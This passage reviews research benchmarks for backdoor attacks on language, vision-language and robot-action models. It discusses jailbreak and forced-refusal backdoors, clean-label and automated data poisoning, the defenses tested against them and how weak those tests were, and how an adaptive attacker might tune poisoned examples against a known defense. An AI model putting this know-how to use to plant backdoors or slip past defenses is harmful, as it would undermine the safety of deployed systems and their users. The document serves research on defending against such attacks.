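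| Fine-tuning | Trains on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | Removes half of the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Temperature search | Changes how randomly the model picks words | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | Trains the layers to behave more consistently | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious words during writing | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The paper's table of defenses lists the jailbreak rate without a defense as 96.1%. That seems to be a copying error, because the five figures it is based on are identical to those for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. The paper's main results give 84.2%. Against that baseline, five of the six defenses barely changed the jailbreak rate, and two of them left it slightly higher.

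Li and colleagues suggest that forced refusals are easier to remove than jailbreaks because the model always gives the same answer. Jailbreak answers vary with the request, so there is no single response to suppress. The researchers also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. A defense that works well against forced refusals may therefore offer little protection against jailbreaks, which are more dangerous.

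Even some of the good results on refusals are doubtful. The best temperature for removing refusals was 3.0, which makes a model's word choices very random, so the refusals may have disappeared simply because the text no longer made sense. The researchers' measure of text quality did not change, presumably because they didn't apply it to text generated at that temperature.

AttackVLA shows why attack success alone isn't enough to judge a defense. Li and colleagues tried seven defense setups against BackdoorVLA on one model. Adding a protective sentence to the robot's instructions cut the attack's success rate from 75% to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks. Asking another language model to look for triggers lowered the rate to 55%, and adding random noise to the text or the image didn't help.

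For agents, Feng and colleagues tested only the kind of signal that CleanGen relies on, the probability the model gives to each word. The attacker's words had slightly higher probabilities on average, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to be useful. CleanGen, the best defense in BackdoorLLM, may therefore not work on agents. In AutoBackdoor, standard defenses often left the success rate above 60%. *BackdoorVLM* does not test defenses and lists this as a limitation.

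### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attacker knows which defense the victim uses and designs the attack to get around it. Such an attacker is a harder test of a new defense than an existing attack, and the test matters because real attackers can read published papers. The defense tests in BackdoorLLM, AttackVLA and BackdoorAgent don't include an adaptive attacker.

AutoBackdoor comes closest to an adaptive attack, because its language model checks each poisoned example and revises it. But it checks whether the example looks natural, not whether a particular defense would catch it. It could presumably also run a defense after each round and keep the examples the defense misses, which would make it useful for testing adaptive attacks.

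### What happened to clean-label and video attacks?

None of the main tests in these benchmarks includes the 2020 attack or any other video backdoor. BackdoorVLM uses still images. The robot demonstrations in AttackVLA contain many camera frames, but the models generate each action from a single image and an instruction, so these tests provide little evidence about triggers that develop over time.

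Clean-label attacks have almost disappeared from the group's tests too. In a language model, the answer in a training example serves as the label, and the data-poisoning attacks in BackdoorLLM replace that answer. BackdoorVLA also replaces the robot's recorded movements. BackdoorVLM includes the clean-label attack SIG, but pairs its striped trigger with altered answers.

Shadowcast is the closest thing to a clean-label attack in BackdoorVLM. It makes faint changes to pictures of one thing, such as bananas, so that a model's features for them resemble those of another, such as cars. It never succeeded on either model tested. The researchers point out that its designers meant it for similar concepts, so swapping cars and bananas wasn't a fair test.

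AutoBackdoor reuses part of the clean-label idea without using the name. Recommending a well-known restaurant chain to someone who asks where to eat isn't wrong. A person who reads the poisoned examples one at a time may find nothing to correct, because the bias is visible only across many examples. Unlike a clean-label attacker, though, the attacker in AutoBackdoor chooses the answers.

### How do other researchers test defenses?

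Before the group built its own backdoor benchmarks, Baoyuan Wu and co-authors released BackdoorBench for image classifiers in 2022, which BackdoorLLM cites. The extended version, *BackdoorBench* (2024), covers 20 attacks, 32 defenses, four models, four datasets and five poisoning rates. It reports 11,492 tests of an attack against a defense, about a fifth of the possible combinations, while BackdoorLLM reports just over 200 experiments. BackdoorBench is much stronger on defenses, but the group's benchmarks cover newer kinds of model.

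Abad and colleagues examined how researchers tested defenses in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. They found that datasets, attacks and measures varied so much that readers could rarely compare the results. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defenses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defense took to run. Fewer than half reported the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Without that measure, a defense like the protective sentence in AttackVLA would look perfect.

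They also write that researchers have "largely overlooked" clean-label attacks, although one of the five most common attacks in their survey, SIG, is clean-label. Their experiments on CIFAR-100 show why this gap matters. The clean-label attack Narcissus got past most of the defenses they tried, and the methods that stopped it usually ruined the model's clean accuracy. The best compromise left an attack success rate of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%.

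The survey's account of adaptive attackers is inconsistent. Its introduction says that researchers almost never test defenses against them, but the survey found that about 58% of its 183 papers consider one. By that count, the group's recent benchmarks fall behind common practice. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those papers propose a defense, which is more reason for thorough testing, while the group's benchmarks mainly compare attacks.

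Abad and colleagues also recommend repeating each experiment. When they ran the same test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses. The group reports the main results in its five benchmarks as single figures with no measure of this variation, as it did in 2020. Small differences between attacks or defenses in these benchmarks may therefore be due to chance.

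### Have others adopted the group's tests?

The clearest evidence of outside use is for an older defense, Anti-Backdoor Learning. Abad and colleagues found that it was one of the five defenses researchers most often used for comparison, and the most recent of the five. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, its average clean accuracy fell from 79.9% with no poisoned data to 53.1% with 5% poisoned and 17.9% with 20% poisoned. A new defense can therefore outperform it without being very good.

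BackdoorLLM won first prize in a competition for safety benchmarks run by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. In the final report on the TrojAI program, Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in language models. They mention its finding that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors, but it found the opposite for attacks that edit the weights.

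This shows that other researchers know about the benchmark, but not that they use it to test their own methods. Reuse is easier to trace within the group. BackdoorVLM takes one of its text triggers from BackdoorLLM, and BackdoorLLM includes a version of the group's multi-trigger attack. AutoBackdoor plans to add its code to the BackdoorLLM collection, although it criticizes earlier benchmarks, including BackdoorLLM, for relying on simple tasks with short, predictable answers.
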